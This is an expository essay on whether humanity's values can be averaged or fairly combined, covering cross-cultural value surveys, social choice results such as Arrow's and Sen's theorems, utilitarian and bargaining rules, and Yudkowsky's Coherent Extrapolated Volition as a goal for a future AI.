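There are good reasons to think that many cultures encourage similar values. Schwartz and Bardi attribute the common ranking of the ten values, with benevolence first and power last, partly to human nature. They also attribute it to parents, teachers and leaders in almost every society, who encourage what groups need to function.

Schwartz and Bardi name three such needs, in order of importance. People must cooperate with those close to them, they must be willing to work and solve problems, and they must get enough personal satisfaction to stay committed to the group. Families instil benevolence early because it serves the first need. Self-direction ranks high because it makes people inventive without setting them against one another. Power ranks last because pursuing it often means harming or exploiting others. Schwartz and Bardi present this explanation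 as plausible, not proven.

Their explanation of hedonism is the most relevant to averaging. Pleasure satisfies a biological need, but hedonism ranks only around the middle or below, and one reason they give is that adults have little reason to teach it. If so, people whom nobody had taught anything would rank hedonism higher. A world average doesn't remove this effect of upbringing, because upbringing is similar in this respect nearly everywhere.

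The African exceptions fit the same account. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that the black African respondents put conformity first because they grew up in very large households, with more than ten people on average, several generations and little privacy. Such households need strict rules and obedience, and a child who insists on going their own way causes trouble. Schwartz and Bardi conclude that the common ranking depends on social conditions that most, but not all, countries share. If most people in the world lived in households of ten, the "universal" ranking might be different, even with no change in human nature. Schwartz and Bardi proposed the household explanation after seeing the results and did not test it directly.

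Schools are another shared influence. White and Muthukrishna (2026) found that higher education predicts cultural similarity to Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. In a London School of Economics press release, Muthukrishna says that school systems everywhere still bear "the fingerprints of their Western origins". He warns that researchers who compare university students in Nairobi and New York may greatly underestimate how different the two cultures are.

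Most of the evidence for the common ranking comes from schoolteachers and university students, so their agreement could partly reflect what schools teach. But the 13 samples of adults, who were less educated on the whole, had almost the same average ranking as the teachers, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of scores. Schooling probably doesn't explain most of the agreement, at least in those 13 countries, although nearly everyone there has been to school for some years.

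Greenfield (2013) argues more broadly, in *Sociodemographic Differences Within Countries Produce Variable Cultural Values*, that cultural values adapt to living conditions. In her account, people in isolated, poor, rural communities that live off their own produce tend to put the group first, while people in rich, commercial, well-connected cities tend to put the individual first. As nearly every country has built cities, schools and communication networks, most of the world has moved toward putting the individual first. If she is right, city life and commerce now push most of humanity's values in the same direction, and averaging over all of humanity would leave almost all of that effect in place.

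Greenfield also expected these changes to make countries more alike and the people within each country more varied. In the World Values Survey, however, disagreement within countries has not generally risen, and country averages have moved apart. *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* reports a 28 percent increase in the spread of those averages across all 40 questions. Countries can move apart even when pushed in the same direction, if they respond at different speeds.

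*Societal Value Culture* (2014), Schwartz's reply to Greenfield, Yamagishi and other critics, argues that ethnic, religious, professional and family cultures influence people more directly than the culture of the whole society does. A national average therefore combines the influence of the national culture with the influences of these smaller cultures, each in proportion to its membership. An average for Nigeria, for example, depends on the shares of Christians and Muslims in its population, just as the world average depends on their shares of the world's population.

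### The average itself moves

The world average of people's values has changed on many topics within a generation. Human biology hardly changes in that time, so the average probably doesn't show what people value apart from culture.

Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms, which are unwritten rules about how to behave in places such as an office or a park. They compared the answers with data from twenty years earlier and found that norms worldwide had become more permissive overall, but less permissive towards the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. A world average from the earlier data would therefore have given different answers about what people find acceptable.

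The same holds for broader values. *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* cites a study by Santos and colleagues in which 39 of 53 countries moved towards values of independence, such as self-expression, between 1960 and 2011. Some countries seem to be moving the other way, but opposite movements cancel out in the average only when they are equally large.

One could answer that these changes bring people closer to the baseline. Inglehart argued that economic development shifts people from obedience towards self-expression, and an optimist might add that security lets people act on what they wanted all along. On this view, culture and hardship distort people's values, and the distortion fades as countries grow rich. Even if this is true, an average over today's population still contains the distortion, and the values of rich and secure people would be a better guide.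 A traditionalist could argue the opposite, that wealth and advertising draw people away from their real values. The average is the same whichever view is right, so we can't use it to choose between them.

### The average that nobody holds

The 6.1 in the example has no variation because it is a single number, but averaging doesn't change the variation among people. If everyone in the world scored exactly 6.1, there would be no cultural disagreement, yet the overall average would be the same as in a world with averages of 7, 6 and 4, where there would be plenty.

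The distinction matters when somebody acts on the average. The mean has the smallest average squared distance from people's scores of any single number, so it is a sensible guess about a stranger. But in the example, the third culture is 2.1 points from the world average and accounts for 68 percent of the squared distance between cultures and the average, though it has only a fifth of the people. A rule suited to the average of 6.1 would fit the second culture almost perfectly but the third badly.

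If schools taught everyone to hold the average values, differences between people might actually shrink. But that would be a cultural change, and it would need a justification beyond the fact that those values are the average.

On divisive questions, the average may describe hardly anyone. For example, Jackson and Medvedev use a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always) for whether divorce is justifiable. In the latest surveys, Australia averaged 0.74 and Pakistan 0.15. The midpoint, about 0.45, was Australia's average when it was first surveyed, but Pakistan's has never been close to that. If people count equally, the average is about 0.21, because Pakistan has roughly nine times as many people. Neither figure describes a moderate view that Australians and Pakistanis share.

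Such a midpoint is useful for some questions but not others. A budget between what two camps want can be a reasonable compromise, even if it is nobody's first choice. But if half a town wants its shops to close on Friday for Muslim prayers and half wants them to close on Sunday for church, the midpoint is Saturday, which is absurd because it helps neither group attend worship.

An average profile can be rare even when the average score on each value is the most common one. Suppose scores on each of ten values follow a bell curve, and someone counts as average on a value if they are within half a standard deviation of the mean. About 38 percent of people would be average on any one value. If the values were independent, only about 7 people in 100,000 would be average on all ten. Real values are correlated, which changes the figure, but people who are average on all ten would still be unusual.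 Models that keep the whole distribution of values preserve information about how values combine in actual people.

### Do averaged values conflict with one another?

Another objection is that an average is a worse set of values than the ones that went into it, as well as an unrepresentative one. This argument arose in a debate over whether to give a powerful AI system the average of everybody's values. It assumes that each person's values fit together. Someone who cares about tradition usually cares about conformity too, and has arranged their life and opinions so that the two rarely clash with anything else they value. Averaging may undo this arrangement.

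A simple model makes the argument exact. Let *v<sub>i</sub>* be how strongly a person holds value *i*, from 0 to 1. For each pair of values, let *w<sub>ij</sub>* be a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how far the two recommend the same actions. It is positive if they usually agree and negative if they usually clash. These weights depend on the world, so they are the same for everybody. A person's internal conflict is

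*conflict = −Σ w<sub>ij</sub> v<sub>i</sub> v<sub>j</sub>,*

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. Holding two clashing values strongly raises it, and holding two compatible values strongly lowers it.

Now compare two quantities. The first is the average of everyone's conflict, which depends on the mean of the product *v<sub>i</sub> v<sub>j</sub>*. The second is the conflict of an imaginary person who holds every value at its average strength, which depends on the product of the two means. Subtracting the first from the second gives

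*extra conflict from averaging = Σ w<sub>ij</sub> × [mean(v<sub>i</sub> v<sub>j</sub>) − mean(v<sub>i</sub>) × mean(v<sub>j</sub>)] = Σ w<sub>ij</sub> × Cov(v<sub>i</sub>, v<sub>j</sub>).*

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when people who hold one value strongly tend to hold the other strongly too, and negative when they tend to hold it weakly. The sum is positive if, on the whole, people who hold a value strongly also hold compatible values strongly and clashing values weakly.

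Suppose one person cares only about tradition and another only about novelty, each at full strength, and the two values always clash, so that *w* = −1. Neither person has any internal conflict. In their average, each value has a strength of 0.5, and the conflict is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If the two values were fully compatible, with *w* = +1, the average would have a conflict of −0.25, lower than either person's. If people held their values independently of one another, averaging would make no difference.

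The model also implies that a person assembled by taking each value from a different, randomly chosen human being would have, on average, exactly as much conflict as the averaged person. If real people's values are more coherent than those of this assembled person, then averaging raises conflict.

Surveys suggest that the sum is positive in practice. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values* reports that Schwartz and Cieciuch's questionnaire reproduced the predicted order of 19 values around Schwartz's circle across cultural groups. Compatible values are neighbours on the circle, so people's priorities follow the pattern of compatibility that the theory describes. But nobody seems to have measured the weights in the model, so we can't say how large the extra conflict would be.

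The second part of the argument concerns stability. If people adjust their values until no small change would reduce the conflict among them, existing sets of values are stable, but an average of them may not be. For example, value B might be fully compatible with values A and C, which clash with each other. One person holds B and C at full strength and A not at all, and another holds A and B at full strength but not C. Each has a conflict of −1. Their average holds A and C at 0.5 and B at 1, with a conflict of −0.75. Raising A to 1 lowers the conflict to −1, so someone with the averaged values would have a reason to change them.

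This example is weaker than it seems, because the two original people's values aren't firmly stable either. The first person could raise A from 0 to 1 and then lower C from 1 to 0, reaching the second person's values without conflict increasing at any step. In this case, the model gives people no reason either to change their values or to keep them.

A more serious reply is that low conflict doesn't make values good, since a fanatic with a single goal has no conflict at all. Someone buying bread may want a loaf that is both large and cheap. These aims clash because large loaves cost more, but the sensible response is to balance them, not to stop caring about the price. One can answer that moral rules are harder to balance, because a person who believes both in loving their enemies and in serving as a soldier can't simply settle on a bit of each. But this shows at most that some conflicts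 are bad, while the model counts all of them.

People's views may also be coherent for dubious reasons. Opponents of abortion often think both that it gravely harms the fetus and that a ban would do women little harm. Supporters of abortion rights often think the reverse on both points. The two beliefs on each side have no necessary connection, and people may have joined them because it is uncomfortable to admit that the policy they favor does harm. An averaged view would treat both harms as serious, so it would have more internal conflict than either original view, but it may be closer to the truth.

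The average of many forecasts usually beats most of the individual forecasts, but this supports averaging only where people are trying to get the same fact right, as forecasters are. The abortion dispute includes some factual disagreement, for instance about what a ban would do to women's lives. To the extent that people want different things, though, their average has no common target to approach.

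Covariance, like variance, splits into a part within cultures and a part between them. If the split is roughly the same as for the variance of basic values, most of the extra conflict in the model would come from differences within cultures, and would already appear when averaging the people of a single country. On religion and sexuality, where countries differ much more, averaging over the whole world would add a larger share of the conflict.

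## Can a fair rule combine values that conflict?

Workable rules for combining conflicting values exist, but each gives up something that most people would expect of a fair rule. A few mathematical results show that certain goals are impossible, most importantly that of always producing a complete and consistent group ranking from people's individual rankings alone. Most of the results show only that people must choose between rules, and that choice affects which groups get their way.

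### What everybody agrees on

The least controversial rule is that if every person prefers one option to another, the group should too. Economists call this the Pareto principle. It can't impose one culture's values on another, because it doesn't apply if even one person disagrees.

For the same reason, the rule settles very little. It gives only a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. The five imaginary people who scored five values in the first section disagree about the order of every one of the ten pairs. If people ranked two options by tossing a coin, three people would all agree a quarter of the time, and ten people once in 512 times. Real people agree more often than that, but they need a rule only for the questions on which they disagree.

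A group could fill the gaps by treating every disputed pair as a tie. Everyone can then veto any change, which favors those who prefer the status quo.

### Three communities and one school system

Majority voting settles many more questions, but its results can contradict each other. Suppose three communities of equal size must choose a policy on religion in state schools. They can keep religion out of schools, teach all pupils a shared course about every religion, or pay for separate faith schools.

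| Community | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | No religion | Shared course | Faith schools |
| Small minority faith | Shared course | Faith schools | No religion |
| Strict believers | Faith schools | No religion | Shared course |

Each ranking makes sense. The secular community dislikes separating children by religion more than it dislikes religious content. The minority wants others to know about its faith. The strict believers would rather teach religion at home than have a school present theirs as one among many.

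In a vote between no religion and the shared course, no religion wins by two communities to one. The shared course beats faith schools by the same margin, and so do faith schools against no religion, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. If two policies are voted on first and the winner then faces the third, the third always wins. For example, if the first vote is between no religion and the shared course, no religion wins but then loses to faith schools. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore get any of the three results.

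The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They are not inevitable. If three voters each picked one of the six possible rankings at random, the chance of a cycle would be 1 in 18.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings into a group ranking meets all of the following conditions.

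| Condition | What it requires | What giving it up costs |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings people hold | It works only where opinions happen to follow a suitable pattern |
| Social ordering | The result is a complete ranking, perhaps with ties but without cycles | The group may have no best option |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group | The rule sometimes overrides everybody |
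| Non-dictatorship | No person's strict preferences prevail in every case | One person, and so perhaps one culture, decides |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two | Opinions about a third option can reverse the result |

Relaxing the second condition slightly doesn't help much. Suppose the group's strict preferences must be consistent but its ties need not be. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that every rule meeting the conditions is then an oligarchy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains. In an oligarchy, some set of people gets its way whenever its members agree, and each member can block any strict preference that goes against their own. If the set includes everyone, this is the universal veto again.

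Independence is the condition that critics most often give up. The Borda count, a well-known rule that lacks it, gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. Suppose one voter ranks four options A, B, C, D, and two others rank them B, A, C, D. If the four places earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter then moves B to the bottom, B falls to 9 points and A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B. Voters can exploit this by lying about their rankings, and Borda is said to have told critics who raised the problem that his scheme was for honest people.

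There is also a moral case against independence. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) borrows an example in which there are two options for five kindergarten children. In the first, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. In the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. Four of the five children prefer the first option, and a rule that uses only the children's rankings of these two options can't account for how much more the fifth child has at stake.

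Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to have people grade options instead of ranking them. When the number of people is odd, ordering options by their median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, reworded for grades. Late in life, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem had left this possibility out. But the method requires people to mean the same thing by each grade. If one person's "good" may be another's "excellent", the grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's applies.

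Arrow's theorem shows that no fair rule can always produce a complete ranking from rankings alone. Value surveys collect grades, such as "very much like me", so the theorem doesn't directly prevent anyone from combining their results. But anyone who combines grades has to show that they mean the same in every culture, a condition that Schwartz and Cieciuch did not expect their questionnaire to meet.

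### Wishes about how others should live

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, found a conflict between unanimity and personal freedom that involves fewer assumptions. His example has two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, then a scandalous novel. Either Prude or Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he thinks the shock would do Prude good, and his second choice is to read it himself. Two principles apply here. Each man decides what he himself reads, and the group respects any preference they share.

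1. If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, only Prude's reading is at stake. He prefers nobody, so nobody is better than Prude.
2. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, only Lewd's reading is at stake. He prefers to read it, so Lewd is better than nobody.
3. Both men would rather have Prude read it than Lewd, so Prude is better than Lewd.

Together, the two principles rank Prude above Lewd, Lewd above nobody, and nobody above Prude, so whatever the group chooses, one of the principles ranks another option higher. The proof doesn't use Arrow's independence condition, and it gives each man control over only one pair of options.

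The cycle arises because both men care about what the other reads. Many survey questions about values ask for similar wishes about other people's lives. When a heterosexual respondent says whether homosexuality is justifiable, the answer is mostly a view about how others should live. Countries differ most on sexuality, so pooling the world's answers would bring in many of the wishes that cause the paradox.

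One response is to ignore wishes about other people's private lives. Lewd then reads the book, even though both men would rather Prude read it instead. Most liberals would accept this, since respecting a unanimous wish matters less when it comes from two people trying to interfere in each other's private lives. The men could also agree that Prude will read the book in exchange for Lewd not reading it, but somebody would have to check that Prude does.

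Sen's result therefore forces a choice that liberals, at least, can make without much regret. The choice is harder across cultures because people disagree about what is private. Some parents regard a child's religious education as entirely their own business, while others think it concerns the whole community. Anyone designing a rule that protects private life has to take a side in that dispute before the rule can combine people's values.

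### Adding up utilities

Rankings leave out how much people care. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 how to include it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit him with arguing for adding up everyone's welfare, a step that Mill and other utilitarians had taken for granted.

His theorem uses gambles. If a person chooses between gambles consistently, we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Harsanyi assumed that every individual is consistent in this way and that the group is too. He also assumed that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to any choice:

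*U = a<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>u<sub>2</sub> + … + a<sub>n</sub>u<sub>n</sub>.*

With a stronger unanimity condition, all the weights *a* are positive. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that the result holds approximately when the assumptions nearly hold. But the theorem doesn't fix the weights, and the outcome can depend entirely on them.

In a hypothetical town with one swimming pool, Amina wants separate hours for men and women, Ben wants mixed swimming, and both would hate to see the pool close. Bold type marks the winner.

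| Option | Amina | Ben | Sum | Sum with Amina's numbers halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate hours | 10 | 5 | **15** | 10 |
| Mixed swimming | 4 | 10 | 14 | **12** |
| Closure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Amina's 4 for mixed swimming means she finds it exactly as good as a gamble with a 40 percent chance of separate hours and a 60 percent chance of closure. If we halve her numbers, mixed swimming gets 2 and separate hours 5, and 2 is still 40 percent of 5. Both sets of numbers describe the same preferences, and no choice she makes could show which is right. Yet halving the numbers changes the winner from separate hours to mixed swimming. To choose between the sets, we need an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person gains or loses more than another from the same choice.

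Peitler and Schlag avoid this judgement by giving everyone the same scale, from 0 for a person's worst option to 1 for their best. The table's original numbers already follow this rule, except that they go up to 10. With this method, the result depends on which options are included. Suppose the council could also sell the site to a casino. Ben thinks this is no worse than closure, so his scores stay the same. For Amina, the casino is as far below closure as closure is below separate hours, so her scores become 0 for the casino, 5 for closure, 7 for mixed swimming and 10 for separate hours. Adding the casino, which nobody wants, makes mixed swimming win by 17 to 15.

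Peitler and Schlag describe two versions of the method. One sets the scale by the options available, and the other by every option that could become available in a given setting. The second version counts the casino even if nobody has proposed it, so somebody has to decide which possibilities belong to the setting. Both versions assume that the distance from a person's worst option to their best matters equally for everyone, even if one person fears for their soul and another has only a mild preference.

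Within a village, people can often tell who would lose more. They know what their neighbours have given up for something in the past and can imagine being in their place. These clues are weaker across cultures. People differ in how openly they show distress and how readily they give high ratings, and someone who has never believed in hell may find it hard to imagine what a believer stands to lose.

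Rough comparisons are still possible and sometimes enough. Suppose we can say only that a point on Amina's scale is worth between half and twice a point on Ben's. Closure still comes last, but the other two options remain unranked, because separate hours win only if her points are worth more than five sixths of his. Sen developed this idea and called it partial comparability. It gives another partial ordering, which ranks more pairs of options than unanimity does.

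Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, regard richer and comparable information about welfare as the most promising way around Arrow's theorem. Sen proved that measuring how strongly each person feels isn't enough if we can't compare those strengths between people.

Some rules don't need such comparisons. For example, we can call a division of fruit fair if nobody would rather have someone else's share than their own. But this test works only for things that people hold separately, and a policy on religion in schools applies to everyone.

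### The median and its limits

Choosing the median avoids both cycles and interpersonal comparisons when opinions lie along a single line. Suppose five people want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 hours of religious instruction a week, and each likes a proposal less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. The median, 2 hours, wins a majority against any other number, because the people who want 0, 1 and 2 hours prefer it to anything larger and the people who want 2, 3 and 5 prefer it to anything smaller. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the median always beats every alternative when an odd number of voters have preferences of this kind.

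The three school policies can't be arranged on such a line. If they could, no community would rank the middle policy last, but each of the three is some community's last choice.

The median also gives people no reason to exaggerate. If the school used the mean, which is 2.2 hours, the person who wants 5 could ask for 19 and get 5. Asking for 19 doesn't change the median. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that a whole family of rules has this advantage. These rules add a fixed set of imaginary ballots, called phantom voters, and take the median of all the ballots. Adding two phantoms at zero hours, for example, lowers the school's result from 2 hours to 1. A rule can therefore encourage honest voting and still favor some results over others, depending on where its designer places the phantoms.

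Most of these advantages disappear when a decision has several dimensions. Suppose three parties, P, Q and R, must decide how much public money faith schools get and how much religion ordinary schools teach. Each choice is a number from 0 to 10. P wants 3 for money and 5 for teaching, Q wants 7 and 5, and R wants 5 and 8. Of any two policies, each party prefers the one closer to its ideal.

| Proposal | Money | Teaching | Distance from P | Distance from Q | Distance from R | Who prefers it to the one before |
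|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting compromise | 5 | 6 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.00 | |
| First change | 6.8 | 7.2 | 4.39 | 2.21 | 1.97 | Q and R |
| Second change | 3.6 | 9.3 | 4.34 | 5.48 | 1.91 | P and R |
| Third change | 3.6 | 0.8 | 4.24 | 5.40 | 7.33 | P and Q |

A majority supports every change, but all three parties like the final result much less than the compromise they started with. Richard McKelvey proved in *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1976) that this is the normal case. Unless the voters' ideals are arranged with unusual symmetry, a series of majority votes can lead from any position to any other. The proof assumes that voters look only one vote ahead and that whoever controls the agenda may propose anything. It shows how much the result depends on the agenda. It doesn't show that real majorities will shift this way, because parliaments have rules and party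 leaders that prevent most such series of votes.

Taking the median of each value separately avoids this problem but can produce a profile that gives no weight to any value. Suppose three people each score a different value (tradition, freedom or equality) at 10 and the other two at 0. The median of every value is then 0. All three people are closer to the mean profile, which scores each value at 3.3, than to the median profile.

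### Agreeing for opposite reasons

In the discussion so far, people have disagreed about what they want but not about what will happen. When they also disagree about facts, their preferences are harder to combine, and even unanimity can be misleading.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. For each of them, winning is worth 1, calling the duel off is worth 0 and dying is worth −5. Each believes that he has at least an 85 percent chance of winning, so a duel is worth at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5, or 0.10, to him. Both prefer to fight, so an observer who respects unanimity would approve of the duel. But the gentlemen can't both be right, because their chances of winning can't add up to more than 100 percent. Whoever wins, their utilities will add up to 1 − 5, or −4, so an observer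 who adds up utilities would call the duel off, whatever the observer believes about the gentlemen's skill.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls this kind of agreement spurious, because people reach the same preference for incompatible reasons. In Mongin's example, an international organisation offers to build a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, Westernised neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and techniques to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The rest treasure that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect it to change very little. At least one group will get something it didn't want, so Mongin argues that their agreement gives the organisation no reason to build the bridge.

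Mongin had already considered, in 1995, an observer who wants to respect every unanimous preference and also to have consistent probabilities and utilities of their own. He showed that if people differ in both beliefs and values, and some technical conditions hold, the observer has to copy one person's beliefs or one person's values. Under the stronger form of the Pareto principle, even copying one person's beliefs or values doesn't let the observer meet both goals.

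The problem remains even if the observer can leave some options unranked. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows this and also lets people consider several probability estimates reasonable to different degrees. The observer must still ignore at least one person's preferences unless some estimate is most plausible to everyone. People whose views are close but not identical may not share such an estimate.

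Mongin showed that a group can't follow every unanimous preference if it is also to be consistent and take everyone into account, but values can still be combined. Gilboa and colleagues require society to follow a unanimous preference only when everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. Society's utilities are then a weighted sum of people's utilities, and its beliefs are a weighted sum of their beliefs. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2013), Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler explain that beliefs need separate treatment because tastes can't be wrong, but if two people's beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken.

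Averaging beliefs can also give the wrong answer, even when everyone has reasoned correctly from what they know. Mongin gives the example of an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks them whether the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball will assume the other person drew a black one, and will say odd. If both say odd, the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is two, which is even. An average of their beliefs would still favour odd. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the same kind of objection to the restricted principle, since people may agree on a probability only because each lacks what the others know.

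Agreement on the name of a value can be just as misleading, because people may mean different things by it, as they do with equality. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025), a paper on combining values to guide AI systems and public budgets, describes two hypothetical people who both put security first, though one wants widespread gun ownership and the other wants strict gun control. A compromise between their meanings of security might satisfy neither.

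### Equal weight for persons or for cultures

Economists usually require a fair rule to be anonymous, which means that the result stays the same if people swap preferences, so everyone counts equally. An obvious objection is that large cultures will repeatedly outvote small ones, perhaps until a small culture permanently loses its language or religious practices.

Giving each culture equal weight prevents this, but it requires a list of cultures. Suppose a large culture has 80 members, of whom 60 favour a policy, and two small cultures have 10 members each, with 3 in each favouring it. The policy wins by 66 to 34 if we count people, but loses by two to one if each culture casts one vote for its majority's view. If the large culture consists of three denominations, each with a majority in favour, and we count each as a culture, the policy wins by three to two, although nobody's values have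 changed. Any group could gain influence by splitting, and there is no neutral way to decide whether Christianity is one culture or several.

If each culture had an equal vote, that vote would also misrepresent many of its members, because people differ much more within countries than between them on most values. Cultures also don't suffer or enjoy anything apart from their members. Giving each person equal weight therefore seems a better starting point, with specific rights to protect minorities from permanent losses.

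Some institutions count both ways. The Council of the European Union, for example, normally needs the support of 55 percent of member states representing at least 65 percent of the population. More proposals fail under such a double test, which again favours whatever is already in place.

### Bargaining instead of adding

Groups that can't agree on weights could bargain instead. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that a fair bargain maximises the *product* of people's gains, measured from what each would get if the talks failed. The advantage over maximising the sum is that nobody has to compare Amina's gains with Ben's. If we halve all of Amina's numbers, every product also halves, so the best option stays the same.

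Suppose the pool closes if Amina and Ben don't agree. Separate hours then give a product of 10 × 5, or 50, and mixed swimming gives 4 × 10, or 40. A lottery with a two-thirds chance of separate hours and a one-third chance of mixed swimming gives a higher product, about 53, because Amina's expected utility is 8 and Ben's is about 6.7. But somebody who maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a lottery to both of its possible outcomes, so Nash's solution breaks the consistency that Harsanyi required of the group, as Peitler and Schlag also point out. The lottery may still seem fair, since it gives both Amina and Ben a chance of their favourite.

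A greater worry is the starting point, which is what each side has if the talks fail. Imagine that Ben can use a pool in the next town, which is worth 4 to him if this one closes. His gains from agreement are now smaller, and the best lottery gives separate hours only about a 27 percent chance. Ben and Amina feel the same about the three options as before, but he has less to lose if the talks fail. In bargaining between cultures, a rich and powerful country would often be in Ben's position. Bargaining may still be the best way to reach a treaty that every side will keep, because a country that can manage without a treaty won't sign one that ignores that fact. But it is a poor way to find out what humanity values, because the answer would depend on how well each side could do without an agreement.

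## Would the differences disappear if people knew more and reflected longer?

Some differences would probably disappear, because many moral disputes rest partly on mistaken beliefs about facts, but it is much less likely that all of them would. In several studies, people seem to share the relevant facts and still disagree, though none of these cases is conclusive. Reflection also has to start from values that people already hold. Improving people's values before combining them may leave fewer conflicts, but somebody still has to choose a rule for those that remain.

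### From one ideal observer to everybody's wishes

Philosophers first idealised a single judge. In ideal-observer theories, an act is right if a perfectly informed and impartial person would approve of it. Roderick Firth gave the best-known version in 1952. His observer knows every fact except the moral ones, can vividly imagine what an act is like for everyone it affects, has no stake in it, and is calm, consistent and otherwise a normal human being. Firth left out moral knowledge to avoid circularly defining right acts as those approved by someone who already knows which acts are right. As the philosopher Jason Kawall explains, the observer in these theories makes an act right by approving of it, rather than merely detecting that it is right.

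Richard Brandt proposed a similar test in 1959, under which one thing is better than another if anyone who was fully informed, imaginative, impartial, calm and otherwise normal would prefer it. The test gives a single answer only if all such people would agree. But normal people grow up in a particular culture, and if upbringing affects what even calm and informed people approve of, those from different cultures may disagree.

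The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed idealising everyone instead of one judge in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He was looking for a goal to give a future superintelligent AI, and suggested that it should work out what people would want under four improved conditions and act on the wishes they would share.

| Condition | Yudkowsky's illustration |
|---|---|
| We knew more | Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so he would want box B. |
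| We thought faster | Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would find a simpler way after another week of thought. |
| We were more the people we wish we were | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to stop hating people. |
| We had grown up further together | People shape one another, so the AI shouldn't predict what each would become alone in a padded cell. |

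Philosophers had already developed much of this for individuals. John Harsanyi and Peter Railton asked what a better-informed version of a person would advise. The Arbital reference page *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* lists both among the theory's forerunners.

Yudkowsky distinguishes short extrapolations of a person's wishes, whose results the person would readily accept once somebody explained them, from long ones, whose results the person couldn't understand. He thinks people who help their friends should keep to short ones, because humans predict each other badly and like to interfere in other people's lives. But deep religious and moral differences are unlikely to disappear after a short explanation. An extrapolation long enough to remove them may produce wishes that people today wouldn't recognise as their own.

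### What counts as coherent

Averaging people's present opinions would not show what they would want if they knew more and reflected longer. Suppose 70 percent of people want to ban a food because they wrongly believe it is poisonous. Support for the ban might almost disappear if everyone knew the truth.

The AI would look for wishes that many people strongly share and few strongly oppose, rather than average everyone's improved wishes. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that wouldn't justify making people eat it now, but it may justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes.

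Where people would still want different things, the AI should leave the options open. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, gives the example that nearly everyone would want the AI not to kill them, but they might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should therefore protect their lives and let them choose their own pizza. If the AI found no shared wishes at all, Yudkowsky wanted it to stop safely and visibly instead of inventing an answer.

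Leaving people alone works well for pizza, but less well for a law that applies to everyone. If, after ideal reflection, half a country would still want abortion to be legal and half would want it banned, an AI that does nothing leaves the existing law in place, which favors the status quo just as a universal veto does.

The proposal also depends on comparing how strongly different people want things, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the 10 percent outweigh the 60 percent. Better knowledge may make such comparisons easier, but Yudkowsky doesn't say how to make them. He treated his rules about coherence as provisional, and soon after writing them he considered letting a strong enough agreement replace the whole procedure.

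That could be dangerous for minorities. Yudkowsky accepted that a united 80 percent might vote to exclude the other 20 percent. He declined to add a bill of rights because the programmers would then be imposing their own values on humanity, and he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. His main safeguard was a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could switch the system off, though he hadn't decided whether this safeguard would be needed.

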